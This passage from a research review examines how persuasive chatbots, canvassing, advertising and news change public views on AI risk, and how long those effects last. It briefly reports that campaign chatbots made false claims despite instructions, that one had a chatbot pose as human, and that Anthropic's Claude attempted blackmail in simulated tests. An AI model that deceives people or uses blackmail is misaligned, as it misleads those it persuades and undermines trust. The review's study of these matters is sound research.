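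A campaign can't rely on its audience to catch false claims. In the contest with expert humans, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Telling a model to be truthful doesn't seem to be enough either. According to Nature Asia, Lin and colleagues' chatbots made inaccurate claims despite such instructions, and made more when they supported right-wing candidates.

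Errors would be especially damaging in a campaign about AI catastrophe, where much of the evidence is contested and sceptics already suspect exaggeration. A chatbot might invent a survey of researchers or describe a laboratory test as a real escape, and an opponent could use a single such transcript to discredit the campaign. As a precaution, a campaign could restrict the chatbot to a long list of claims that staff have checked, and have someone read a random sample of its conversations.

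### Deep canvassing by chatbot

Two studies have tried to automate deep canvassing. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, by Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, 1,108 Americans talked with an AI about either immigration or their taste in smartphones. The immigration conversations reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14.

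Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.6 points lower on a 0–100 scale. The abstract gives no later figure for policy support. The best evidence that policy views can stay changed comes from Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment, in which a chatbot followed instructions adapted from deep-canvassing training materials.

In the transcripts, the biggest changes came after the AI asked about the participant's own experience of immigration, the participant said they had none, and the AI told a story about an immigrant. Exchanges that contained only information didn't predict a change. The finding that facts work better than deep canvassing is still stronger evidence about policy opinions, despite seeming to contradict this pattern, because it came from a randomised comparison between instructions and the pattern didn't. Stories may do more to reduce dislike of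 a group of people.

A chatbot also has no life experience to draw on, so unlike a canvasser, it can't honestly say when it began to worry about AI. It would have to relay a real person's account and say whose it was.

*Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler program on social media that detected what someone was talking about and replied with messages about transgender people that the researchers had written beforehand. The main estimates were positive, but people dropped out of the two groups at different rates. When the researchers accounted for the answers the dropouts might have given, the range of plausible effects included zero. The study therefore doesn't show whether the program changed anyone's mind, or for how long.

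### Signing a petition is different from changing one's mind

A campaign may care more about what people do than about their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had chatbots ask British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as a signatory, a person had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

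In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, the conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 points in the first and 19.7 in the second. The approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for a petition but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign it, raising signing by 16.2 points. Combining all the techniques, including getting people to plan when and how they would act and asking for small commitments before larger ones, raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

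The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing. But they compared only 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and eight in the second, and all eight raised signing by similar amounts. With so few versions, they could have missed a fairly strong correlation. A campaign therefore can't assume that the chatbot that changes opinions most will also be the best at getting people to sign.

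The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, and increased signing mostly among people who already did. This suits campaigns about AI risk because they have many passive supporters.

Signatures also partly avoid the problem of fading, because a signature still counts after the signer loses enthusiasm, and the organisation can use the signer's email address to renew contact. But people may not act a second time. When the chatbots in *AI out-persuades expert humans* asked people to give Save the Children part of a £1 bonus, they raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. When the researchers offered people a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

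### Getting people to talk

Nearly everyone in these experiments was paid to have the conversation. Outside a survey, a campaign has to find people willing to discuss politics with a chatbot for ten minutes.

Chen and colleagues ran advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to chat with a chatbot. The advertisement appeared to 8,253 users and led to 73 conversations in which the user sent at least two messages, a rate of less than 1%. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 100,000 people would produce about 880 conversations. If these had the same 5-point effect that remained after five weeks in the survey, the campaign would gain about 44 supporters. This is probably optimistic, since people recruited through Meta seemed less willing to engage than the survey participants.

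Chatbots can also reach voters by text message. Campaigns send billions of texts each election cycle, and on some platforms volunteers hold two-way conversations with voters. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns now use AI for these conversations. It is much less clear how many are doing so in the 2026 midterms and what they gain from it. A text reaches people who would never click on an advertisement, but they still have to reply and keep replying. A campaign could measure the gain by randomly assigning phone numbers to the chatbot or to an ordinary text.

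People who choose to talk to a chatbot about AI risk will often be worried already. That is a drawback for a campaign trying to convert sceptics, but much less of one for a campaign asking supporters to sign something. For now, asking supporters to sign looks like the better use of chatbots.

### Disclosure and consent

The evidence suggests that campaigners would gain little by letting people think they are texting a volunteer rather than a chatbot. In their 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues had the same chatbot present itself as a human to some people and as an AI to others, and the two versions had the same effect. The margin of error rules out an advantage for the "human" version larger than about a fifth of the total effect.

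In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a written argument for one of four policies. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Support rose by nearly 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. The AI label could still have reduced the gain by up to 3 points compared with the human expert label, and older people did respond less well to it. The policies were obscure, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes, so participants had little reason to care who wrote the message.

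*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. The same might be true of a campaign's chatbot that discusses AI risk, which opponents of AI regulation could easily describe as biased.

To consent freely to a persuasive conversation with a chatbot, people need to know who runs it and what it is trying to get them to believe. Labeling it as an AI isn't enough, because they may still take it for a neutral source when an advocacy group has told it which side to argue. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still changed their views, so disclosing the intent to persuade doesn't seem to eliminate the effect.

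### Using AI persuasion to warn about AI

Some people will object to safety groups using persuasive chatbots at all. One reason to fear advanced AI is that it could manipulate people at scale, and using these chatbots helps make that normal. It would also teach people to accept a machine's account of a subject they most need to think through for themselves. If a newspaper reported that a safety group's chatbot had misled people, the group could lose trust it had spent years building.

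Dependence on AI companies is a more practical worry. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever controls the leading models can decide which positions those models will argue for. A group that criticises an AI company would need that company or a competitor to allow its campaign, unless it used an open model. In the 2025 experiments, a small model that can run on a laptop became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o once the researchers trained a second model to pick its most convincing replies, but this training also made its claims somewhat less accurate.

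The main argument for using chatbots is that opponents can use them too and have more money. Cheap persuasion could help a small charity more than a large company, because the company can already afford as many professional persuaders as it wants. A group that refuses to use chatbots doesn't stop anyone else from using them. A conversation that contains only accurate information may also be more respectful than a frightening 30-second advertisement, because people can ask questions and object.

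The objection is strongest against chatbots that hide their purpose or make whatever claims persuade people, and much weaker against one that people choose to open and that names its sponsor, shows its sources and gives the best opposing argument when asked. Such a chatbot could even demonstrate AI persuasion by asking people for their opinion before and after the conversation, showing them how much it had changed, and explaining that a company or a government could do the same without telling them. Nobody yet knows whether this would make people more worried about AI or just annoyed with the campaign, so a group should test it on a few hundred volunteers before offering it to the public.

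## Why effects fade and what makes them last

Almost every effect measured so far shrinks with time, but at very different speeds. The effect of the Texas television advertisements was gone within about a week, while most of the immigration canvass's effect lasted over four months. Researchers have several explanations for the fading, some much better tested than others.

### Persistence and half-life

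Persistence is the share of the immediate effect that remains at a later measurement. If a conversation raises worry about AI by 10 points and 4 points of that remain after 30 days, persistence at 30 days is 40%. The half-life is the time an effect takes to fall by half, and calculating it requires an assumption about how the effect declines over time.

The simplest shape is exponential decay, in which the effect loses the same fraction of what is left each day. If the effect starts at E₀ and has a half-life of h days, then after t days it is

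E(t) = E₀ × (½)^(t ÷ h)

For an effect that starts at 10 points and falls to 4 after 30 days, the half-life h is 30 × ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5, or about 23 days. Under this formula, every further 30 days multiplies the effect by 0.4, so it would be 1.6 points at 60 days and 0.6 at 90.

But a conversation might change some people's minds for good and others' only briefly. In that case the effect has a stable core, c, and only the rest decays:

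E(t) = c + (E₀ − c) × (½)^(t ÷ h)

The table shows three declines, in points, that all start at 10 and reach 4 after 30 days.

| Stable core | Half-life of the rest | Day 7 | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 days | 8.1 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 points | 15 days | 7.8 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| About 4 points | 4 days | 5.8 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A campaign with a single follow-up at 30 days can't tell these apart, although in one case it has achieved almost nothing by day 90 and in another it has moved opinion by 4 points. The formula has two unknowns, the core and the half-life, so it takes two follow-ups to find them. If the follow-ups are equally spaced and the effects are E₁ and then E₂, the core is

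c = (E₀ × E₂ − E₁²) ÷ (E₀ + E₂ − 2 × E₁)

An effect of 2.5 points at day 60 would give (25 − 16) ÷ (12.5 − 8), a core of 2 points.

A late follow-up is more useful than an early one because the first two declines in the table are almost identical at day 7. But by the earlier sample-size formula, distinguishing 0.6 points from 4.0 at day 90 takes at least 1,400 people in each group, and distinguishing 0.6 from 2.1 takes about 7,000.

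Few studies use this design. *News Framing Effects* (Lecheler and de Vreese, 2019) reviews experiments on framing, which means emphasising one aspect of an issue over others. Most had only one delayed measurement, and researchers rarely explained its timing.

In studies with two follow-ups, part of the effect sometimes persists after the rest has faded. According to *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), the effect in the newspaper op-ed experiment fell by about half over ten days and then stayed at that level for up to a month. If it had kept halving every ten days, only an eighth would have been left by day 30. The chatbot results only hint at the same pattern, because they come from two studies that used different models and issues. In one British study, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the effect had lost the same share every month, about 1% would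 have remained after five months, but the later study found 14% at five to ten months.

Persistence is the ratio of a later effect to the initial one, and both are uncertain, so estimates of it can vary widely. Baum and colleagues tested news stories for and against breaking up large technology companies, then asked people a week later how many companies they would break up. The effect of a video from the left-leaning channel MSNBC fell from 0.49 companies to 0.23, a persistence of 47%. The effect of MSNBC articles rose from 0.17 to 0.24, a persistence of 141%, while the effect of articles from the conservative Fox News almost disappeared. True persistence probably varied less than these estimates suggest. The margins of error were wide, and only 38% of the people who read articles came back for the second survey.

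### The speed of decay in advertising

The most detailed estimates of half-life come from Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*. They matched about 12,000 telephone interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign to the advertisements that had run in each person's media market over the previous six weeks. Because the volume of advertising varied from day to day and dipped at weekends, they could see whether people's preferences followed that day's advertisements or older ones.

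Each viewing of an advertisement on the day of the interview had 38 times the effect of a viewing in the previous six weeks. Hill and colleagues estimated that the effect had a half-life of about four days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the half-life was one to two days.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed shape of the decline. The same presidential data gave a half-life of 11 days under exponential decay and 2 days under a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. The flattening curves fitted slightly better, and they suggest that some of the effect lasted at least six weeks. The lower races showed no sign of a lasting effect, but few of those candidates had advertised early enough for one to be detected.

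Hill and colleagues' study is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because campaigns chose where to advertise. The researchers adjusted for differences between markets and weeks, and they found no effect among the 7% of people who watched no television news, which supports their finding. In actual county election results, advertisements from the day before the election had about 28 times the effect of those from the preceding six weeks, so even a short-lived change of opinion matters if people act on it before it fades.

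Small lasting effects can also add up. In a simulated presidential race where one candidate ran twice as many advertisements as the other for six weeks, the remaining effect of the first five weeks' advertisements was about as large on election day as the effect of the last week's. For candidates in lower races, Hill and colleagues conclude that votes can be "rented" but not bought, meaning that advertising wins them only briefly. Brief gains are of little use to groups that want AI laws, since they rarely have a fixed date to aim for.

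### Forgetting

The most obvious explanation for decay is that people forget the message, but forgetting matters in only one of the two ways of forming an opinion that psychologists distinguish. In memory-based judgement, people who are asked for an opinion put one together from whatever reasons come to mind, so a message influences them only while they can recall it. In on-line judgement, people update their opinion as each piece of information arrives, and they can keep that opinion after forgetting the information.

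*The Responsive Voter* (Lodge, Steenbergen and Brau, 1995) found strong support for the idea that people form a running verdict as they take in information. In the experiments, people read the policy positions of invented candidates and rated the candidates after a delay. Their ratings reflected everything they had read, including positions they could no longer remember.

However, the participants read all the positions in one sitting, whereas people normally follow politics over time. Hill and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Dona-Gene Mitchell gave people one new position a week, and the latest position dominated each rating. *How Quickly We Selectively Forget*, which reports two experiments lasting several days, also found that people remembered recent information better and gave it more weight.

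Hill and colleagues think most people who see political advertising judge candidates from what they remember, while a minority update an overall opinion as they see each advertisement. That would produce the pattern in their presidential data, a large effect that quickly disappears and a small one that lasts. It could also explain why advertisements shifted less educated voters more and why those shifts faded sooner. But the researchers inferred this explanation from how the effects faded and did not observe how people formed their opinions.

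### Return to earlier loyalties

People might remember a message well and still drift back to the view that fits their party, their friends and the news they usually follow. For example, someone who has a moving conversation about AI on Saturday may go back on Monday to colleagues who think it is all hype.

People may return to their earlier views partly because of what they choose to read. Lecheler and de Vreese describe an experiment in which participants chose their own articles over several weeks and kept choosing ones that agreed with their existing views. But one experiment by Baum and colleagues suggests that an effect can last even when people choose what they read. They assigned people to read an article on legalising marijuana, and a week later let them choose what to read next. The effect of the Fox News article was 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.22 in the third survey,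 about two weeks after the first, though given the margins of error it may not have grown. The MSNBC article had no significant effect at any point.

Party loyalty is the hardest explanation to test, because forgetting also returns people to their original views. A short reminder should restore much of the effect if people have forgotten the message, but do little if loyalty has pulled them back. If loyalty is the cause, the effect should also fade fastest among supporters of whichever party opposes the message. Neither US party has a settled position on AI safety for voters to return to, so the pull of loyalty is probably weaker than in an election.

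### Cancellation by opposing messages

An opponent's message can wipe out an effect that would otherwise have lasted. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) reports two experiments on this, one about the Patriot Act (a US surveillance law) and one about limits on urban growth. Participants received arguments for and against in different orders and at different intervals.

When people heard both sides at once, the arguments cancelled out. When the arguments came days or weeks apart, most people ended up closer to the side they had heard last, because the effect of the earlier argument had faded.

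In the Patriot Act experiment, Chong and Druckman also asked some participants to judge how much each statement changed their support for the law, which encourages people to form an opinion as they read. They asked others to rate only the statements' style. People who formed an opinion as they read held on to it and gave more weight to the earlier message. Hill and colleagues note that in the urban growth experiment, the effect of strong arguments had mostly gone after 21 days, except among the few people who most enjoy thinking hard.

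An AI campaign that gets people to reach a considered view early should make them more resistant to later opposing messages, but an industry group that reaches them first would have the same advantage.

*How long do news framing effects last?* (2016), a review of framing experiments, found that most studies reported effects beyond the first exposure, but how long they lasted depended heavily on whether people also met competing frames. In Lecheler and de Vreese's own experiments, the most recent frame usually had the stronger effect. The exception was when the second frame came within about a day of the first, presumably because people still had the first in mind. They also cite evidence that an opposing frame is less likely to cancel an opinion that people hold with certainty.

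Some of the fading may also occur because people stop giving answers out of politeness, a possibility that *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* raises too. If an unrelated pollster surveyed people a day later, their answers would reflect much less politeness, and they would not yet have forgotten much.

### What might make an effect last

Researchers have randomly varied opposing messages, effortful thought, repetition and stories, but the evidence that new information helps effects last comes mainly from comparisons between different people or different studies.

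**Effortful thought.** According to Petty and Cacioppo's Elaboration Likelihood Model, the best-known theory of persuasion, people who think through an argument form longer-lasting opinions than people who respond to surface features such as an attractive speaker. Older laboratory experiments tried to produce this kind of thought by, for instance, making participants write out their reactions to a message or confront what their views implied about their values. These techniques often made the change last longer, although Hill and colleagues note that they were obtrusive. Canvassers and chatbots may prompt some of this thought by asking a question and waiting for the answer, which a television advertisement can't do.

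That might be why the effects of conversations seem to last longer than those of advertisements. Comparing the two sets of studies doesn't show this, because they also differ in length, subject and audience. A proper test would give everyone the same arguments, have half the people read them and the other half discuss them, and then measure both groups' opinions twice.

**Personal narrative.** For the master's thesis *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) had an AI chatbot argue for legalising the sale of kidneys. Sheen randomly assigned 632 Americans to a control group, who wrote a paragraph about their own view, or to one of four styles of argument. The chatbot either appealed to overall benefit, moral duty or emotion, or told a story. All four styles changed attitudes at first, but only the story still had a significant effect after seven weeks.

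This is weak evidence that the effects of stories last longer, because only 449 people remained at seven weeks, or about 90 in each group. Even if earlier answers explained 60% of the variation in later ones, a comparison between groups of that size would reliably detect only effects above about 0.26 standard deviations. The other styles may have kept nearly as much of their effect without the study detecting it. Sheen also found no overall difference in persuasiveness between the styles.

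The immigration canvass doesn't settle whether stories make effects last longer, either. The version without stories had no detectable effect to begin with, so there was no way to compare how quickly the two versions' effects faded. The canvass suggests only that stories make an effect larger.

In a second experiment, Sheen found that people who remembered the AI conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, but how accurately they remembered the argument was unrelated to the change. This fits the idea that people update an overall judgment as they hear arguments and can keep that judgment after forgetting the arguments. The finding is only a correlation, though, and changing their minds may have made the conversation more memorable to people.

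Lecheler and de Vreese describe a model in which the duration of a message's effect depends on what someone already knows. A message has little or no lasting effect if it contains nothing new or if the person lacks the background to understand it. Effects should therefore last longest when the message is unfamiliar but the person knows enough to make sense of it. Some framing studies do find the most persistent effects among people with moderate political knowledge.

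The researchers measured knowledge rather than assigning it, and moderately informed people differ from others in many ways. The model still matters for AI messaging, because most people have already heard that AI could be dangerous, and a technical account of how training can produce unintended goals will lose most listeners. A campaign could test the model directly by randomly assigning some people to get a short explanation of how companies train AI before they hear the warning.

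Effects also seem to fade faster on issues that are often in the news, as AI clearly is. But negative frames seem to outlast positive ones, which favours warnings about AI.

Baum and colleagues found no reliable gain from a second article on marijuana a week after the first, but their estimate was too imprecise to show whether repetition helps. Two Fox News articles could have had anything from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one. No combination of articles had more than 148 readers, and the researchers concluded that an adequate test would need an unrealistically large number of readers.

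If one message raises support by 4 points and a second adds 1 more, detecting that extra point would take roughly 15,700 people per group. That is the number needed even if people's earlier answers explain 60% of the variation in their later ones.

Other experiments on repetition give mixed results. Baum and colleagues cite one in which a second exposure had a further but smaller effect, and another in which it added nothing. Communication Currents summarises an experiment on repeated news framing in which the effects had vanished after six weeks. Chong and Druckman found that repetition mattered only for strong arguments.

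Repetition can still help, because a new message can replace an effect that has faded even if it doesn't build on the previous message. Hill and colleagues think political communication has most of its long-term influence through a continuous flow of messages. A campaign that relies on repetition has to keep paying for new messages, however, and should describe its result as an opinion it is maintaining.

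### When the news arrives every month

The longest-lasting effects mostly came from experiments on subjects that changed slowly. News about AI moves quickly, and a six-month follow-up may come after half a dozen widely reported incidents, product launches and warnings.

News can have a longer effect than advertising. Hill and colleagues used graphs from research on reports of American deaths in Iraq to estimate that the fall in support for the war had a half-life of about 30 days. Suppose an AI incident raises public worry by 4 points with the same half-life, and a similar incident follows every 30 days. If the effects simply added together, worry would eventually swing between 8 points above its starting level just after an incident and 4 points just before the next. If each incident only restored the original 4-point rise, worry would swing between 4 points and 2. The evidence on repetition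 is too weak to show which is more realistic, and real news would also include reassuring stories that lower worry.

News can shrink a campaign's effect even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose a conversation raises the share of people worried about AI from 50% to 60%, while the comparison group stays at 50%. Over the next six months, a series of incidents persuades another 8% of the comparison group. The people who had the conversation already accept the point, so they stay at 60%. The effect has fallen from 10 points to 2, a persistence of 20%, because the comparison group has mostly caught up. The conversation worked by convincing people earlier, but the numbers look the same as if people had forgotten it.

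When the gap between the canvassed group and the comparison group shrinks, researchers can look for the reason by reporting each group's level of worry at every survey, as well as the difference between them. If worry holds steady in the canvassed group but rises in the comparison group, the news has probably made the comparison group more worried. If worry in the canvassed group falls back towards the comparison group's level, people are forgetting the message or hearing opposing arguments. Both can happen at once, and then the levels alone won't show how much each contributed.

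It also helps to spread the conversations over several months and randomly assign the dates. A big story will then reach some people two weeks after their conversation and others two months after, while the comparison group shows the effect of the story alone. Researchers could then see whether news revives a fading effect, perhaps by reminding people of what the canvasser told them. Existing research offers little guidance on this. *Conceptualizing long-term media effects on societal beliefs* (2021), a review of leading communication journals, found that few studies had looked explicitly at long-term influence.

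Because the latest message tends to win, a campaign has reason to hold back some money and volunteers. If it uses everything on one push in March, it will have little left when an incident in June makes people receptive, or when opponents reply. The campaign could prepare short messages that connect likely kinds of incident to the policy it wants, then send them within days of an incident to people it has already spoken to. Sending them to a randomly chosen half of those people would show whether the reminder has any effect beyond that of the news.

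## Whether arguments and stories about AI catastrophe change minds

Researchers have run only a few experiments on belief in an AI catastrophe. In the largest, headlines about the danger raised that belief by about 3 to 7 points on a 0–100 scale. A long reading seems to have raised it more. But all of these effects were measured right after the message, and nobody seems to have surveyed the same people again, even a day later.

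### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from the first half of 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each person in the main groups saw five news headlines with short introductions. One group saw only warnings of catastrophe, another only warnings about harms AI already causes, and a third only good news about AI. A comparison group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content more than in tone.

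People then rated how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the catastrophe headlines raised this rating by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about 7 and 6 points on a 0–100 scale. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31, or about 3 points out of 100. This last rise was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

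The capability question is a loose measure of belief because respondents rated how likely it was that AI would cause the problem "or be capable of causing" it, and someone can think AI capable of killing everyone without expecting it to happen. Hoes and Gilardi also asked how likely a catastrophe was within ten years, which is closer to what campaigners want to change, but the article's text doesn't report how far the headlines moved that answer. They measured petition signing too, but the article doesn't give the result.

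Some of the rise may come from people guessing what the researchers wanted, which isn't hard after reading five headlines in a row about AI destroying humanity. But five headlines is little exposure, about what someone might see in a week of bad news about AI, so an effect of several points is fairly impressive.

The experiments mainly tested a common complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from nearer harms. If it does, reading the catastrophe headlines should have made people less concerned about those harms. In the first experiment, readers instead rated AI as slightly more capable of causing them. In the second, readers rated the impact of nearer harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale, equivalent to about 5 points on a 100-point scale, which just missed significance after the same correction. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, didn't reproduce the drop.

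So a few headlines don't seem to make a person worry less about other problems. They could still displace other stories in a newspaper or other items on a regulator's agenda, which a survey of individuals can't detect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of describing AI as if it were human, also leaves that possibility open.

### A longer reading

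Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people far more to read. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", affects how people see it. They randomly assigned 815 Americans with no background in computer science to one of five packets of articles. Four packets contained neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems (the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon), in human-like or mechanical wording.

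The fifth packet, which the researchers called "Doomsday", went to 97 people. It contained seven or eight pages of excerpts from three sources: the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report by the company Anthropic on simulated tests in which its model Claude attempted blackmail. The researchers included the packet to check that a single reading session could change people's answers at all.

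The researchers chose alarming texts because earlier work suggested that such framing can shape views of AI, citing Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen's *Framing affects support for the development of artificial intelligence in the United States* (2025). As its title indicates, that study is about support for developing AI, and people can withdraw that support without believing that AI will cause a catastrophe.

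After the Doomsday packet, people rated AI's effect on society 0.40 lower on a five-point scale and were less confident that testing can make AI safe. Their views on whether AI will replace human workers hardly changed. They agreed slightly less than before with statements about humans losing control of AI, though Hou and colleagues treat that result as inconclusive.

Agreement oddly fell in all five groups, probably because the second survey used much stronger statements than the first, and fewer people agree with strong statements. The first survey used mild statements, such as that people may become too reliant on AI, while the second included the statement that people may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off.

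Because the researchers assigned the packets at random, the other groups can be used to estimate how far agreement would have fallen anyway. Hou and colleagues don't report this comparison for the Doomsday packet, but it can be calculated from their published averages. The group that read about recommendation systems is the closest to a placebo group. The table shows the average change on each five-point scale, with the difference between groups converted to a 0–100 scale.

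| Belief | Doomsday packet | Recommendation systems | Difference (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.08 | −12 points |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.15 | −12 points |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.72 | +15 points |

By this comparison, the reading raised fear of losing control by about 15 points. The published p-values imply a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way, if answers varied about as much in both groups. But the difference was only about 5 points when compared with the group that read about language models, perhaps because one of that group's articles explained that nobody fully understands how these models work.

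An effect of 15 points would be large, but the conditions favored persuasion. The researchers paid each person $16.50, the task took 38 minutes on average, and they excluded anyone who did badly on a reading test. If a campaign sent the same pages to a list of voters, most would probably stop after the first paragraph. None of the questions mentioned extinction.

Human-like wording made little or no difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured "no effect" on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. Years of hearing that AI "wants" things could still have some influence, but a campaign has little reason to debate whether to use such wording in a leaflet.

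### Written arguments and counterarguments

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a more direct test of belief in catastrophe, a survey the research group calls "small and scrappy". It covered about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one of eleven short arguments, then estimated again.

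In the main round, estimates rose by only about 1.3 percentage points on average. About 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. If the arguments had no effect and people changed their estimates at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Two of the real arguments did worse than the dummy at getting people to raise their estimates, and readers found only two more compelling. Either the real arguments were weak, or many people didn't read closely, or their answers mostly reflected something other than the argument.

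The first round went differently because each argument came with a list of counterarguments. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. If people had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 80 tries. After AI Impacts dropped the counterarguments, estimates went up overall.

This should worry campaigners, since opponents will supply counterarguments even if the campaign doesn't. But the first round had only 40 people, and AI Impacts compared it with later rounds instead of randomly assigning people to see the counterarguments, so the rounds may have differed in other ways too. The answer format alone made a big difference. People who used a slider changed their estimates much more often, in both directions, than people who typed a number or picked a range.

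The counterarguments also came last, which they usually wouldn't in a conversation. One commenter suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which might restore some of the argument's effect. The result supports the earlier concern that a canvasser who tells voters that researchers disagree will be less persuasive that day.

The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, did worst. The argument was that experts give substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", to human extinction. The same commenter pointed out that people who had given a higher number may have moved down towards 5%. This is plausible because estimates in the survey averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Quoting a figure like 5% to show that the risk is serious could therefore make some people less worried, so campaigns should test the sentence with and without the number.

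The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people using very destructive tools or change coming too fast. Arguments about AI systems as dangerous new agents ranked lower. With eleven arguments and such small changes in estimates, the ranking is mostly useful for choosing which ideas to test again.

### Vivid stories

Stories about a single victim seem to worry people more than statistics do. Researchers tested this on 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, using short stories about AI risks such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that described the scale of the problem in numbers. Both versions raised concern, but the version about one victim raised it more, and readers found it more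 vivid.

The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. Unlike the others, it was invented and set in the future, which suggests that a campaign can make a catastrophe vivid before one has happened. But such a story isn't evidence that the event is likely. People may worry more because they can picture the event, without thinking it any more likely, and a question about "concern" doesn't distinguish that worry from a belief that the event will happen.

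An attack with a nerve agent is also much easier to picture than humans losing control of AI. Readers already know what poison does, but a writer describing loss of control has to explain why the AI would do harm and why nobody could stop it. The more the writer explains, the less the story resembles the short ones in the experiment.

### Media tests and a pilot without an untreated group

Other studies report bigger changes, but their designs are weaker. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. The Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risks, asked participants how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next century, both before and after they read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN clip of Stephen Hawking's warning. The average estimate rose 6.8 points,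 from 13.5% to 20.3%.

That rise is close to the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, though the two questions differ. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of the rise here came from politeness, or from people making a new guess about a question they had never considered. In the AI Impacts survey, more than a third of people changed their estimates even though the average barely moved.

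The Observatory also asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction. More than 90% didn't mention AI at first. After the article or video, 40% on average either added AI or ranked it higher, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on what they had seen. People could list AI just because they had seen something about it moments earlier, so the result would be better evidence of persuasion if they still listed it a month later.

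The Existential Risk Observatory counted a rise in a person's estimate as an effect and a fall as no effect. Applying that rule to the AI Impacts survey would give a 20% success rate for the arguments and leave out the 15% of people who moved the other way.

Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, reports a pilot study of 100 people, 20 of them his friends and family. Each person read one of four short texts and then said whether it had changed their views. Of the 100, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. The whole survey took about three minutes on average.

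Wilson's design can't show that short texts can influence concern, though he calls this a definitive finding. He didn't ask people for their views before they read a text, and every group read one. Graham and Coppock found that people who are asked whether something changed their minds often report what they already thought. The answer options were also unbalanced, with three degrees of "more concerned" and only one of "less concerned".

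Wilson did assign the four texts at random, so he could compare them with one another. A story about humanity gradually losing control scored highest, averaging 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, against 1.24 to 1.52 for the others. This fits the evidence on vivid stories, but differences of that size would arise by chance fairly often with only 25 readers per text. The text on expert opinion came second, whereas an appeal to expert opinion came last in the AI Impacts survey. Wilson's text may have been better, or people may like to report that experts have worried them even when their estimate of the danger hasn't risen.

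### An evening at Harvard

The most recent before-and-after study took place at a public talk on 11 March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed the argument for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a physicist who raised objections, and took questions from the audience.

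*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 of the roughly 180 people present completed a survey both before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%; 29 people raised their answers and 6 lowered them.

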